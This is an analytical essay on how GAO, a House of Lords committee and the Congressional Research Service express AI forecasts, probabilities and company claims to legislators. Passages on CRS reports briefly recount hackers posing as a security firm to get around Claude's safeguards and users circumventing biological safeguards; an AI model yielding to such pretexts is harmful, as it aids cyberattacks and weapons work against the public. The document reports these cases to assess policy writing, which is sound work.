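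GAO notes an objection to this in an endnote. Some experts think that abilities only appear to emerge suddenly because of how researchers measure them. Suppose a test has ten-step problems and gives credit only when every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about 0.1% of the problems. If it improves to 90% a step, it will solve about 35%. The score jumps even though accuracy on each step has risen steadily, and a researcher who had measured single steps could have seen the improvement coming.

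This dispute matters for legislators. If the experts in the endnote are right, careful measurement can give some warning of new abilities, and Congress could fund it. Otherwise, lawmakers need rules that will work even when an ability appears without warning. GAO gave the objection one sentence and did not say which side had the better evidence.

None of these reasons rules out a forecast that admits its uncertainty. GAO tells its staff to extrapolate where possible when they assess emerging technologies, and lists scenarios and trend extrapolation among the methods they can use. It suggests giving high, middle and low estimates where effects are uncertain. It has also judged other immature technologies. For an assessment of climate engineering, staff interviewed scientists and officials, held a meeting of experts, and then rated the readiness of various techniques on a standard scale. In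 November 2024, GAO started a series of horizon-scanning reports about technologies that could affect Americans in the long term.

### The cost of caution

GAO's caution has benefits. It did not repeat any executive's date for AGI, so none of its reports lost credibility when a predicted 2025 date passed. Both parties in Congress rely on GAO's audits. A bad forecast about AI could give members an excuse to ignore its findings on defence contracts or Medicare, and OTA's experience with missile defence suggests that a good forecast could be nearly as dangerous for the agency.

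In September 2025, a week after GAO published its note on agents, Samuel Hammond told a House subcommittee that agents would soon manage tasks that take a full working day. He left out METR's 50% success rate, but he gave members a measured quantity, a rate of growth and a date. GAO's note gave them one figure for what agents could do, with no indication of whether it was rising, and an anonymous forecast for 2028 that is hard to test. METR's estimate passed a full working day the following May, and Hammond's testimony had prepared members for that much better than GAO's note had.

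GAO has also made predictions of its own, writing in both its June 2024 and April 2025 reports that generative AI "may dramatically increase productivity" and adding in the second that it "could revolutionize entire industries". These predictions have no date or measure of success, so no outcome could prove them wrong. GAO's high standard of evidence led it to leave out specific, testable forecasts, but it still included vague ones that sound a lot like the companies' advertising.

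GAO had good reason to give no date for AGI. Experts disagree by decades, the term has no settled definition, and eight company interviews would have added little. GAO had much less reason to avoid projections for the next year or two. By September 2025 METR was publishing its measurements, and GAO could have shown members the trend, explained the 50% threshold and offered low, middle and high projections for 2027. That would have taken a few paragraphs and required no confidential information from companies.

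GAO could also make better use of its access to the companies. It could send all eight the same written questions, such as how often their best internal model completes a fixed set of week-long tasks and what they expect that rate to be in a year. It could then publish the answers by company, leave blanks where a company refused, and return a year later to compare the predictions with the results. The companies might stop talking, because the interviews are voluntary and anonymity is probably part of why staff speak freely, and GAO would then lose some candid background information. In the October 2024 assessment, though, the companies' private answers about training data contained little they had not already published.

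## Putting a likelihood into words

GAO mostly avoided estimating likelihoods, while the House of Lords committee used phrases such as "almost certain" and "a realistic possibility". Most members will never read the evidence behind these phrases, so the wording may be all they learn about a risk.

A statement of likelihood is useful only if the reader knows what event it refers to, over what period, and roughly what probability the words stand for. The committee defined its events fairly well because it borrowed an official scale of harm, but it was less clear about the probabilities.

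### What counts as a catastrophe

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took its likelihood scale from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023), the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country.

| Level | Economic cost | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
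| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 |

The thresholds rise steeply. The 2017 WannaCry cyber attack hit 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, according to a news report the committee cited. That cost makes it only a "limited" event, and an attack would have to cost more than 100 times as much to count as catastrophic. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, and an event would have to kill more than ten times as many to count as catastrophic by number of deaths.

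The top level has no upper limit, so it would include both an accident that killed 1,001 people and human extinction. The committee therefore treated existential risk as a separate category.

The government scores each risk on seven kinds of impact, including damage to essential services and to the environment, and combines the scores. The committee used only deaths, casualties and cost, and called its categories approximate. It was inconsistent about how to combine them. In paragraph 130 it described a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" more than £10 billion in financial damage, but in paragraph 140, its formal conclusion, it wrote of thousands of deaths "and" tens of billions in damage.

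If criminals used an AI system to shut down several banks, costing the country £15 billion but killing nobody, this would be a catastrophe under paragraph 130 but not under paragraph 140, which requires both many deaths and high costs. The two together can't be more likely than either alone, so the committee's conclusion that catastrophes are "not likely" is a weaker claim than it would have been under the earlier definition. The change was probably accidental. It matters most for cyber attacks, which can cost a great deal without killing many people, and the committee had named destructive cyber tools as one of its most plausible routes to catastrophe.

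### Over how many years

The National Risk Register assesses malicious risks, such as terrorist attacks, over two years, and accidents and natural hazards over five. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period for malicious risks is shorter because these threats can change much more quickly. The committee acknowledged in a footnote that its three-year period matches neither.

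AI risks fall into both groups. Using a model to help make a biological weapon would be a malicious risk, while the failure of a model that ran part of the electricity network would be an accident. The committee discussed both kinds of risk, which the government would have assessed over different periods.

The likelihood of an event can depend heavily on the period considered. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance would be about 3% over three years and 10% over ten. The yearly chance of an AI disaster probably isn't constant, because the models keep changing, so members cannot safely multiply a three-year estimate to get a ten-year one.

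The government classes AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that builds up gradually, and assesses it separately from the risks on its chart of likelihood and impact. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wanted the assessment of chronic risks to look 15 to 25 years ahead and to include extreme risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, still classes AI as a chronic risk. It considers how AI affects other risks, such as cyber attacks, but gives members no probability for an AI catastrophe.

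### The probability yardstick

UK intelligence analysts express likelihood with a fixed set of phrases called the probability yardstick. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current percentages for these phrases. This guidance comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose team sets standards for government analysts.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
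|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The ranges have gaps, so an analyst who thinks something has a 22% chance must round it up or down. Analysts give each judgement a separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low. The rating depends on how good the information is, how carefully the analysts have examined it and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. An analyst could call an event highly unlikely with low confidence to warn readers that the estimate may soon change.

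The committee did not mention the analysts' likelihood scale when it forecast trends and security risks. It called the risk register's table of harms a "helpful yardstick", but that table measures damage. Still, several of the committee's phrases match the analysts' scale, including "realistic possibility" and "remote chance", which are unusual in ordinary speech. The 2023 risk register also prints the scale two pages before the table the committee copied, so the committee's staff had probably seen it.

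The committee did not have to follow the scale. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's (PHIA) *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* states that the rules apply to government intelligence analysts. *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* requires those analysts to explain any other wording they use for probability. The committee mixed phrases from the scale with others, such as "less likely", "not likely" and "not plausible", and explained none of them. A reader who knows the scale may therefore think the committee's wording is more exact than it is.

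### The Lords' phrases as numbers

If the committee did use the yardstick, its main forecasts would mean this:

| Event | Committee's wording | Chance of the event on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk materialises within three years | "Almost certain" not to | At most about 5% |
| Existential risk materialises within ten years | "Highly likely" not to | About 10–20% |
| Existential risk materialises, no period given | "Remote chance" | At most about 5% |
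| Unexpected, game-changing leaps in capability | "Realistic possibility" | 40% to just under 50% |
| Open models outclass the best closed ones within three years | "Unlikely" | About 25–35% |
| Catastrophe within three years | "Not likely" | No such phrase |

The figures for existential risk cannot all be right, because the chance that an event ever happens must be at least as high as the chance that it happens within ten years. In one sentence of paragraph 154, the committee used terms that, on the yardstick, give the ten-year risk a probability of at least 10% and the undated risk a probability of no more than 5%.

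The contradiction disappears if "highly likely" means "at least 80%", with no upper limit. The committee could then have thought the chance of avoiding an existential disaster for ten years was 98%, which leaves a 2% chance of disaster, consistent with a remote chance. Many people use "highly likely" this way.

Even the most worrying surveys the committee cited fit this looser reading better. If human-level AI has only a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, a disaster that depends on it must have less than a 10% chance by early 2034, so those surveys don't support a risk estimate of 10–20%.

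However, the looser reading gives members much less information. "At least 80% likely not to happen" covers both a 1% risk and a 20% risk, and a minister might reasonably respond to these very differently. The government's 2026 guide, for example, gives a future pandemic a 5–25% likelihood over five years and calls that "high", while its 2023 register gives the same 5–25% band the yardstick label "highly unlikely". Both labels are defensible, because a 10% chance is low for most purposes but high for a disaster as large as a pandemic.

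Converting the committee's words with the official table gives a risk of 10–20% over the decade, or about 5–11% in five years if the risk is spread evenly. That would put existential risk in roughly the same band as a pandemic. The committee can hardly have meant this, since it told the government not to let the subject distract it from more immediate risks.

Paragraph 155, the formal conclusion, omits "remote chance", so the contradiction does not appear there. The committee had written that it "seems" highly likely that existential risks will not materialise within ten years, but the conclusion also omits "seems". That word was the closest the committee came to rating its confidence in this forecast, and it was a useful warning because the committee had so little evidence about the later years of the decade.

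"Remote chance" is also broad, covering everything from 0% to 5%, a range that the 2023 risk register divides into three bands at 0.2% and 1%. Under an older government method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included in the national assessment. A risk at that threshold and one 5,000 times as likely would both count as remote chances.

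### "Realistic possibility" and "not likely"

In paragraph 24 the committee saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps in AI's ability to solve real-world problems. On the yardstick this is nearly an even chance, but a reader without the table might think it meant 10%, or only that the idea was not far-fetched. In the previous paragraph the committee used the same phrase for linking LLMs to machines that move, where there was already some evidence of progress. It seems unlikely that the committee had worked out the same probability for an extension of work under way and for an unexpected leap.

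The committee also wrote that the leaps were difficult to forecast. An intelligence analyst would probably have called them a realistic possibility, meaning a near-even chance, with low confidence. Taking that chance seriously would affect how members read the forecast about catastrophe. If, for illustration, a leap has a 45% chance of happening within three years and one leap in ten leads to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe by this route alone is 4.5%. The committee did not explain how its two forecasts fitted together, so members cannot tell whether it thought leaps would usually be harmless or had not considered the connection.

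The committee's conclusion and summary call catastrophes "not likely", which is even harder to convert into a probability. In ordinary English the phrase usually means "unlikely", or 25–35% on the yardstick. But the committee would hardly have added that there was "no cause for panic" if it saw a 30% chance of more than 1,000 deaths within three years. Taken literally, "not likely" only rules out "likely", so it could mean anything below about 55%. The committee also said that nobody could rule a catastrophe out, which excludes only a probability of zero.

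The 2023 risk register offered a better way to say this. It scores likelihood as well as harm, in five bands from below 0.2% to above 25%. The register explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because all the risks in the register are relatively unlikely. The committee copied only the scale of harm, so "not likely" could fit any of the five likelihood bands. If it had scored AI catastrophe on both scales, members could have compared it with a national power cut or a nuclear accident, after allowing for the different time periods.

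The committee used stronger language about jobs. It did not find "plausible evidence" of imminent, widespread unemployment caused by AI, and in its conclusion it wrote that such unemployment was "not plausible". The second claim is stronger, because a lack of evidence that something will happen doesn't show that it won't, especially when the technology is new. The nearest yardstick phrase is probably "remote chance", but it is hard to say whether the committee would have accepted its 5% ceiling.

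### How readers understand the words

Official bodies in the UK use the same words for different probabilities. The Ministry of Defence's *Risk Assessment MF5010 and MF5010A Guidance Notes* (2023) define "unlikely" as 5–29%, whereas intelligence analysts use the word for about 25–35%. A 10% risk is "unlikely" on the ministry's scale and "highly unlikely" on the analysts' scale. Although the scales serve different purposes, the same minister might read both.

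Government lawyers have had a similar problem. The UK government's *Legal Risk Guidance* (2015) warned that lawyers sometimes used the same words to mean different things and different words to mean the same thing. Some gave percentages, others wrote of a "significant chance of winning", and others used traffic-light colours. As a result, ministers did not always have an accurate picture of the legal risks they were taking.

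The best-known example comes from American intelligence analysts, who told policymakers in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate and later ran the office responsible, recalled in 1964 that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had understood the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had agreed on a sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely, and a cross-party committee could easily do the same.

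The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested phrases from the UN climate panel's reports on ordinary readers in 24 countries. Readers tended to think the phrases meant probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but understood them better when the panel's percentages appeared alongside. If members of Parliament read the Lords report the same way, they would think "almost certain" meant less than 95%, and so would think existential risk within three years more probable than the committee did.

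The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment says that the yardstick's ranges draw on academic research and match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. This probably helps, but an average can hide disagreements as wide as the one Kent found. Readers who have never seen the table have no reason to use its definitions.

### Should members get percentages?

The main official argument for using words is that numbers look too precise. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so "55%" would suggest a calculation that nobody had made. This objection is stronger for AI than for floods, because there is no long record of past AI disasters. A number can also quickly lose its context. A newspaper could turn "a 10–20% chance, with low confidence" into a headline about the Lords predicting human extinction. The "p(doom)" figures at the Senate forum had the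 same weakness.

Giving a range avoids much of the objection about precision, and the government already publishes ranges in its risk register. A committee that thought a risk was below 5% could say so without pretending to know whether it was 1% or 3%. The Lords committee also quoted survey percentages and Epoch's wide range for future costs, so it did not object to uncertain numbers in principle.

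Numbers also make mistakes easier to see. If the drafters had written percentages beside their phrases in paragraph 154, somebody would probably have noticed that the ten-year risk was larger than the undated one. Percentages might also have improved the committee's questions, by giving it a good reason to go back to each company for a figure and the reasoning behind it. If a company had refused, members would have learned something about how far to trust its general reassurance.

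A committee has to agree, which makes it hard to give a range. The 13 members of the Lords committee might have accepted "not likely" for quite different reasons and never settled on a range, which is a real problem if the inquiry has to finish on time. But if half the members thought the risk was below 1% and the others thought it was 20%, the government would need to know that. The committee could publish both estimates with a sentence on why members disagreed.

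For catastrophic risk, the committee could have written something like this: "We think there is less than a 5% chance that AI will cause more than 1,000 deaths in the UK before February 2027. Our confidence is low, because there are no agreed warning signs and we have little independent evidence about unreleased models." The 5% is only an example, and members might have chosen a higher figure. This wording would have been about as long as the original, and ministers would have known which event the committee meant, when the period ended and why they should ask again before then.

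## Presenting a disputed forecast neutrally: the Congressional Research Service

The Lords committee said, if loosely, how likely its forecasts were. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) rarely do. When experts disagree about what AI will be able to do, a CRS analyst usually writes that some argue one thing and others another, and leaves members to judge who has the better case. This habit comes partly from CRS's rules, but probably more from what happened to analysts who drew firm conclusions.

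### Nonpartisan, objective, neutral

The law that governs CRS forbids partisan bias but not conclusions. It requires the service to help committees decide whether a proposal is advisable, estimate its probable results and evaluate the alternatives. It also requires the Librarian of Congress to give CRS complete research independence. If a bill on retraining depended on how soon AI could do most office work, an analyst who estimated the date would be doing what the law describes.

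CRS holds itself to a stricter standard than the law requires. In its published statement of values, it promises objective as well as nonpartisan work and says that its analysts justify their assumptions, recheck facts and vet their sources. A draft goes to the analyst's colleagues and manager, then to reviewers for the research division, and finally to a central office that checks it against the service's standards. CRS doesn't publish the reviewers' comments, but outsiders can compare successive versions of a product because CRS's public website holds every version published since 2018, according to East Carolina University's library catalogue.

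CRS also describes itself, in a disclaimer on its products, as "nonpartisan shared staff" to committees and members. A committee's own staff can build a case for the chair's position, but CRS analysts may have to brief a bill's sponsor and its main opponent on the same day.

The best-known dispute over these standards was about taxes. In September 2012, weeks before a presidential election, the CRS economist Thomas Hungerford compared top tax rates since 1945 with economic performance. He found that cuts in the top rates had little association with saving, investment or productivity growth, but appeared to be associated with a growing concentration of income at the top. In November, The New York Times reported that CRS had withdrawn the report, against the advice of its own economics team, after Senate Republicans complained. They said Hungerford had not allowed enough time for tax cuts to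 take effect, and objected to phrases such as "tax cuts for the rich". CRS published a revised version in December with much the same conclusions.

A good reviewer might have made the complaint about timing, and CRS could have dealt with the phrases in an afternoon. Its managers instead withdrew the report, which gave analysts a reason to avoid conclusions on contested questions.

Some analysts felt this pressure before 2012 and others after. Louis Fisher, a specialist in the separation of powers who had worked at CRS since 1970, clashed with its managers in 2006, objecting that their demand for neutrality kept specialists from stating conclusions their research supported. He moved to another part of the Library of Congress. Kevin Kosar, who left CRS after about a decade, wrote in 2015 that pressure from a partisan Congress had made it harder to write frankly.

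Fisher's complaint depends on a distinction between objectivity and neutrality. An objective analyst follows the evidence even when it favours one side, while a neutral analyst avoids favouring either. The two would write much the same thing when the evidence is evenly split, but when it is lopsided, the neutral analyst will make it look more even than it is.

### Capability claims in CRS's own voice

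CRS analysts state some claims without attributing them to a source. Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, has written or co-written most of the service's general products on AI. In June 2023, in the first version of her short note on generative AI, she wrote that the models "have been shown to have capability overhang", which she defined as hidden capabilities that developers and users did not anticipate but that emerge as models grow. In a longer CRS overview of AI that August, she defined it as capabilities that researchers "have not uncovered or thought to test for yet".

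The first definition describes a bigger model gaining an ability that nobody expected, which makes it hard to forecast what the next model will do. The second describes a model already on sale that has an ability nobody has looked for, which more testing would find. A senator deciding whether to fund tests of existing models would want to know which problem was the real one. The August wording also has a logical flaw, because nobody can show an ability that researchers have not uncovered, only point to past cases in which an ability was found late.

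By the April 2025 version of the short note, Harris had replaced "capability overhang" with the statement that the models had "demonstrated emergent abilities", keeping almost the same definition as in June 2023. GAO had already told Congress that some experts think abilities only seem to emerge suddenly because of how researchers score the tests. This objection doesn't fully refute her wording, since developers may fail to anticipate an ability that careful measurement would have predicted. But Harris left it out and presented emergence as fact, although this is one of the few scientific arguments that bear directly on whether anyone can forecast AI progress.

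Harris made other unattributed judgements in the same note, some of them sceptical. She wrote that so-called reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, "still frequently make mistakes", but she didn't give an error rate or say what kind of task she meant. In 2025 she also dropped "drastically" from her 2023 statement that larger models had "drastically improved capabilities".

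In the August 2023 overview, Harris put two quotations from Stanford University's annual AI Index side by side. According to one, yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal". According to the other, AI models were "starting to rapidly accelerate scientific progress". The AI Index had made the first remark while explaining that models were getting close to the maximum score on older tests. Models near the maximum can improve only slightly, so measuring their progress requires harder tests. Harris left out this context, which makes the quotations look like a disagreement about the pace of progress, when the first mostly reflects the limits of old benchmarks.

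Readers can also miss whose testimony a report is quoting. Harris wrote in the overview that AI systems "pose grave security challenges" for which the United States is unprepared, including new cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons. She was quoting Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who had testified to a Senate committee that March, but she named him only in a footnote. Many members would assume that the warning came from CRS or from the intelligence agencies, which she was discussing in the same paragraph.

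### How company claims enter

CRS analysts usually attribute company claims more carefully than that. In *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Harris examined a Chinese start-up that had surprised the American industry that January. She wrote that its V3 model had scored about as well as leading American models on several benchmarks, "according to the company's reporting", and called its low costs "purported".

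She also gave members information to help them judge the cost claim. DeepSeek had reported that training V3 cost less than $5.6 million, using 2,048 chips from the American company Nvidia, while outside estimates put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $79 million. Some analysts objected that DeepSeek's figure covered only renting the chips, and that buying them would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Members learn why critics doubt the number, which is much more useful than being told only that critics disagree.

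Harris could have taken the comparison further. The $79 million for GPT-4 falls within the range Epoch gave the Lords for the cost of renting the compute to train a leading model in 2023, so the GPT-4 and DeepSeek figures probably measure roughly the same thing. If so, the 14-fold gap is more meaningful than the objection suggests, even though neither figure is the full cost of building a model.

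She was less even-handed in her choice of verbs. She wrote that DeepSeek "reports" using various technical innovations and that American companies had "demonstrated" some of the same ones, but her example was what Microsoft, Google and Meta had reported about their own work. In the 2023 note on generative AI, she had also listed GPT-4's improved scores on simulated professional exams without mentioning that they came from OpenAI. Companies in both countries have much the same incentive when they evaluate their own models, though members may reasonably trust a familiar American company more than a new Chinese one.

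Attribution of claims failed more seriously in CRS's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), by Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler. The report describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic said it had detected in September 2025 and blamed on hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers posed as a legitimate security firm to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude, and "allegedly" automated 80–90% of an operation against about 30 organisations. Up to this point in the report, members of Congress could tell that the account was Anthropic's.

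Theohary and Sayler then wrote, without attribution, that the campaign "marks the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack". In the next sentence, they wrote that some researchers question whether it was as successful or as autonomous as reported. If those researchers are right about the autonomy, people may have orchestrated the attack and used AI as a tool, in which case it was not an AI-orchestrated cyberattack. The analysts didn't name the researchers or give their reasons, so a member of Congress has no way to choose between the claim and the doubts about it.

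A paragraph earlier, CRS wrote without attribution that AI agents let attackers perform tasks that normally need teams of sophisticated hackers. It gave the examples of analysing target systems, producing malicious code and examining large amounts of stolen data. Anthropic had given almost the same list, in the same order, when it announced the attack in November 2025. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, later attributed the point to CRS. Peru's Congress translated the note as *Inteligencia artificial agéntica y ciberataques* (2026), with a preface that praises CRS research as objective and reliable. Readers in two countries were thus given a company's description of its own product's dangers as the view of a neutral adviser. The description may well be accurate, but they would probably have wanted to know its source.

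Todd Kuiken attributed claims more clearly in CRS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), which he updated on 16 November. He reported that Anthropic had found people using its models in ways that circumvented its biological safeguards. He included Anthropic's qualifications that these users were "working scientists" and that it did not claim they intended harm. He also presented Anthropic's and OpenAI's policy proposals as the companies' own.

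Kuiken said much less about what the models can do. He explained that a model may "uplift" a person's knowledge or skills in biology, but he gave no test results. He also left out what Anthropic admitted that June about Mythos 5 without its safeguards. That admission was more relevant to Congress than OpenAI's offer of up to $50,000 for defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards, which he did mention.

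In a few cases, CRS analysts used a general phrase in place of an executive's name. Eva Su's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that "some industry observers" foresee an economy of material abundance. The link behind that phrase appears to lead to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Su was writing about whether the government should own part of companies like his, so members needed to know his job. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Lida Weinstock and Paul Tierno, cites "proponents of the technology" who believe it can transform services. That phrase seems to refer to Sam Altman, in a 2021 interview. Anyone reading on a screen can follow the links, but a member reading a printed copy sees only the general phrases.

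CRS was more open about company motives when it discussed regulation. In CRS's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Harris quoted Altman's 2023 suggestion to senators that a new agency license the most capable systems. She also reported that some analysts suspected technology firms of calling for rules to protect their own interests. Su could have added a similar sentence about forecasts of abundance.

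### "Some argue, others"

Kuiken's biosecurity note has a typical balanced sentence, in which he wrote that "proponents and certain developers" of AI models argue that AI will speed up the biosciences, while others "have downplayed the capabilities of AI's current applications". The two groups may not disagree, since the first is talking about the future and the second about the present. A biologist could think both that today's tools are overrated and that their successors will transform the field. "Downplayed" is also a loaded verb, because it implies that the capabilities are more important than the second group admits. Kuiken then pointed out, more helpfully, that someone must make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works.

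In the DeepSeek note, Harris wrote that "some have asserted" that money from the founder's hedge fund freed the company from outside investors, while "others have claimed" that it was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Who funds a company is a question of fact, and each side must have some evidence, even if it is thin. A member of Congress reading the note learned of the accusation but nothing about whether it was true.

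A balanced summary can hide a mistake, as in the macroeconomics note by Weinstock and Tierno. They reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that labour productivity would rise 15% if generative AI automated a quarter of all work tasks. They also reported a study's estimate that AI would add only about 0.53% over ten years to total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital together. They then wrongly attributed to Goldman Sachs an estimate that GDP would rise by up to 0.9% over the same ten years.

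That can hardly be right. If people produced 15% more in each hour and worked the same hours, GDP would rise by about 15%. The 0.9% fits much better with the other study, which is probably a 2024 paper by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a well-known sceptic about AI's near-term effect on growth. The analysts seem to have attributed the sceptical estimate to the optimistic study. They would probably have noticed the error if they had tried to explain why the two estimates differed so much.

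Harris sometimes avoided the problem by citing something measurable. In her report on regulation, she explained that a 2023 executive order had required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no model then in use had reached. She cited an analysis dated 6 May 2025 which found that xAI's Grok-3 had crossed it. Readers can see from this that training compute grew quickly in about 18 months without having to trust a company or its critics, although the figure doesn't show how much more the model could do.

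CRS's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), by the labour policy analyst Elizabeth Weber Handwerker, explains what the effect on jobs depends on, without giving dates or quoting executives. The first factor is whether AI replaces the tasks in a job that need the most expertise or the least. The report notes that factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor, but that AI may spread faster because so much work already happens on computers. It also describes "jagged intelligence", the tendency of a model to do a hard task well and then fail at a similar easy one, such as by recommending that someone walk rather than drive to a car wash. The report would help members of Congress question an executive who forecast mass unemployment, but it would give them little help in judging whether to expect it within five years.

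Handwerker (2025), the first version of a note on case studies, also relied on research that was later called into question. The March 2025 note described a study of an AI tool for materials scientists and said that at the end of the study the company had fired 3% of its scientists and replaced them. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind the paper, which one of its doctoral students had written, so the firings may never have happened. The revised version, CRS's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), has the same date as MIT's announcement, so CRS responded quickly if the two are connected. "The author reports that the company fired 3%" would have remained accurate, but that wording would not have helped a member of Congress who had already repeated the story in a speech.

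CRS analysts do reach conclusions when they can read the evidence for themselves. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ferren and Nguyen, two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the order "marks a shift by the administration toward federal oversight". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), described it as a sign that the administration still had little appetite for regulation. In CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chris Jaikaran and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to CSIS's. They judged that the order "broadly appears to continue" the federal government's existing approach, because it relies on voluntary tests, partnerships with companies and powers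 that agencies already have.

Jaikaran and colleagues also told members what the order left open, including the definition of a "covered frontier model", which officials were to settle with a classified test of each model's cyber abilities. The authors offered no view on how capable such models were or might become. They could explain the order without one, but Congress would need one to decide whether a voluntary scheme was enough.

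### AGI in the text but not in the titles

None of the titles on CRS's list of selected AI products, dated 20 November 2026, mentions AGI or superintelligence. The closest they come is agentic AI, advanced AI and the "race" to develop AI.

The list is weak evidence that CRS has ignored the subject. It is selective and leaves out products that mention AI but focus on something else. Titles are also a poor guide to contents. Theohary and Sayler discussed AGI in their note on cyberattacks, defining it in brackets as a "theoretical form of AI that would be capable of human-level cognition". A senator might also have a careful, confidential 20-page memorandum on when AGI could arrive, and nobody outside the office would know.

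The gap in CRS's public coverage still matters because members were already legislating on the subject. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's duties include analysing the forecast path of AI models that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons, and it must report to the defence committees by 31 January 2027. In June 2026, a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon. Most of the staff who draft such provisions cannot spend weeks on the literature, and a two-page CRS note on what AGI means and why forecasts of it differ would have helped them.

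Theohary and Sayler's definition would be a weak basis for that note. "Theoretical" is fair if it means that nobody has built such a system, but some readers will take it to mean far-fetched. "Human-level cognition" also doesn't specify which tasks and which people to compare, so it would not help members see why forecasts differ.

### The charge of false balance

Journalists are often accused of false balance. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of how American newspapers covered climate change between 1988 and 2002. Just over half the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Scientists were not evenly divided, so reporters misinformed their readers by following a rule of fairness.

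The charge doesn't fully apply to AGI, because AI experts are divided and CRS has no consensus to hide. The usual "some argue, others" sentence misleads in other ways. It omits how many people hold each view, how far apart they are, and which of them would profit if Congress believed them. It also reduces a wide range of opinion to two camps. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035 belongs to neither camp, yet that may be the most useful opinion for a legislator, because a one-in-five chance can justify cheap precautions without justifying a crash programme.

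CRS's defenders can reasonably argue that the service is useful only while both parties trust it. OTA's fate suggests that an adviser can lose support by judging a disputed technology. A wrong forecast would do lasting damage, compared with the small damage each unhelpful sentence does. Members who want an opinion can get one from their own staff, think tanks or the companies, and CRS can be franker in a confidential memorandum than in a published note. An analyst with a background in labour policy or defence has no special ability to predict AGI, so declining to do so is honest.

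The last point is the strongest, but it is a reason against CRS making its own forecast. An analyst can still report the distribution of other people's forecasts and explain who made them, as in ordinary research. The need for trust across parties does not settle the matter either, because the parties have not taken opposite sides on AGI. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the Senate's oversight hearings together, and both took warnings from the industry's critics seriously. A finding that most researchers expect AGI later than company executives do would annoy people in both parties. That could change if one party adopted rapid AI progress as a cause, and CRS would find it easier to make a habit of weighing forecasts before then.

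The tax report also supports the defenders less than it seems to. The December version kept Hungerford's conclusions, and CRS survived. CRS lost some of its reputation for standing by its analysts by withdrawing the report, not by publishing it.

### One sentence, three ways

An analyst writing about the date of AGI could draw on a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in late 2023. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

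| Approach | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Bare balance | Some experts expect AGI within a few years, while others think it is decades away or may never arrive. |
| Balance with weights | In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, while the heads of some AI companies have predicted AGI in the 2020s. |
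| Verdict | AGI will probably not arrive before 2030, but the chance is high enough that Congress should plan for it. |

The first sentence is safe because it can hardly be wrong. An analyst could have written it in 2016 and could probably write it again next year, whatever happens in between. Because it refers to everyone as an expert, it also gives a chief executive who is raising money the same standing as an academic who is not.

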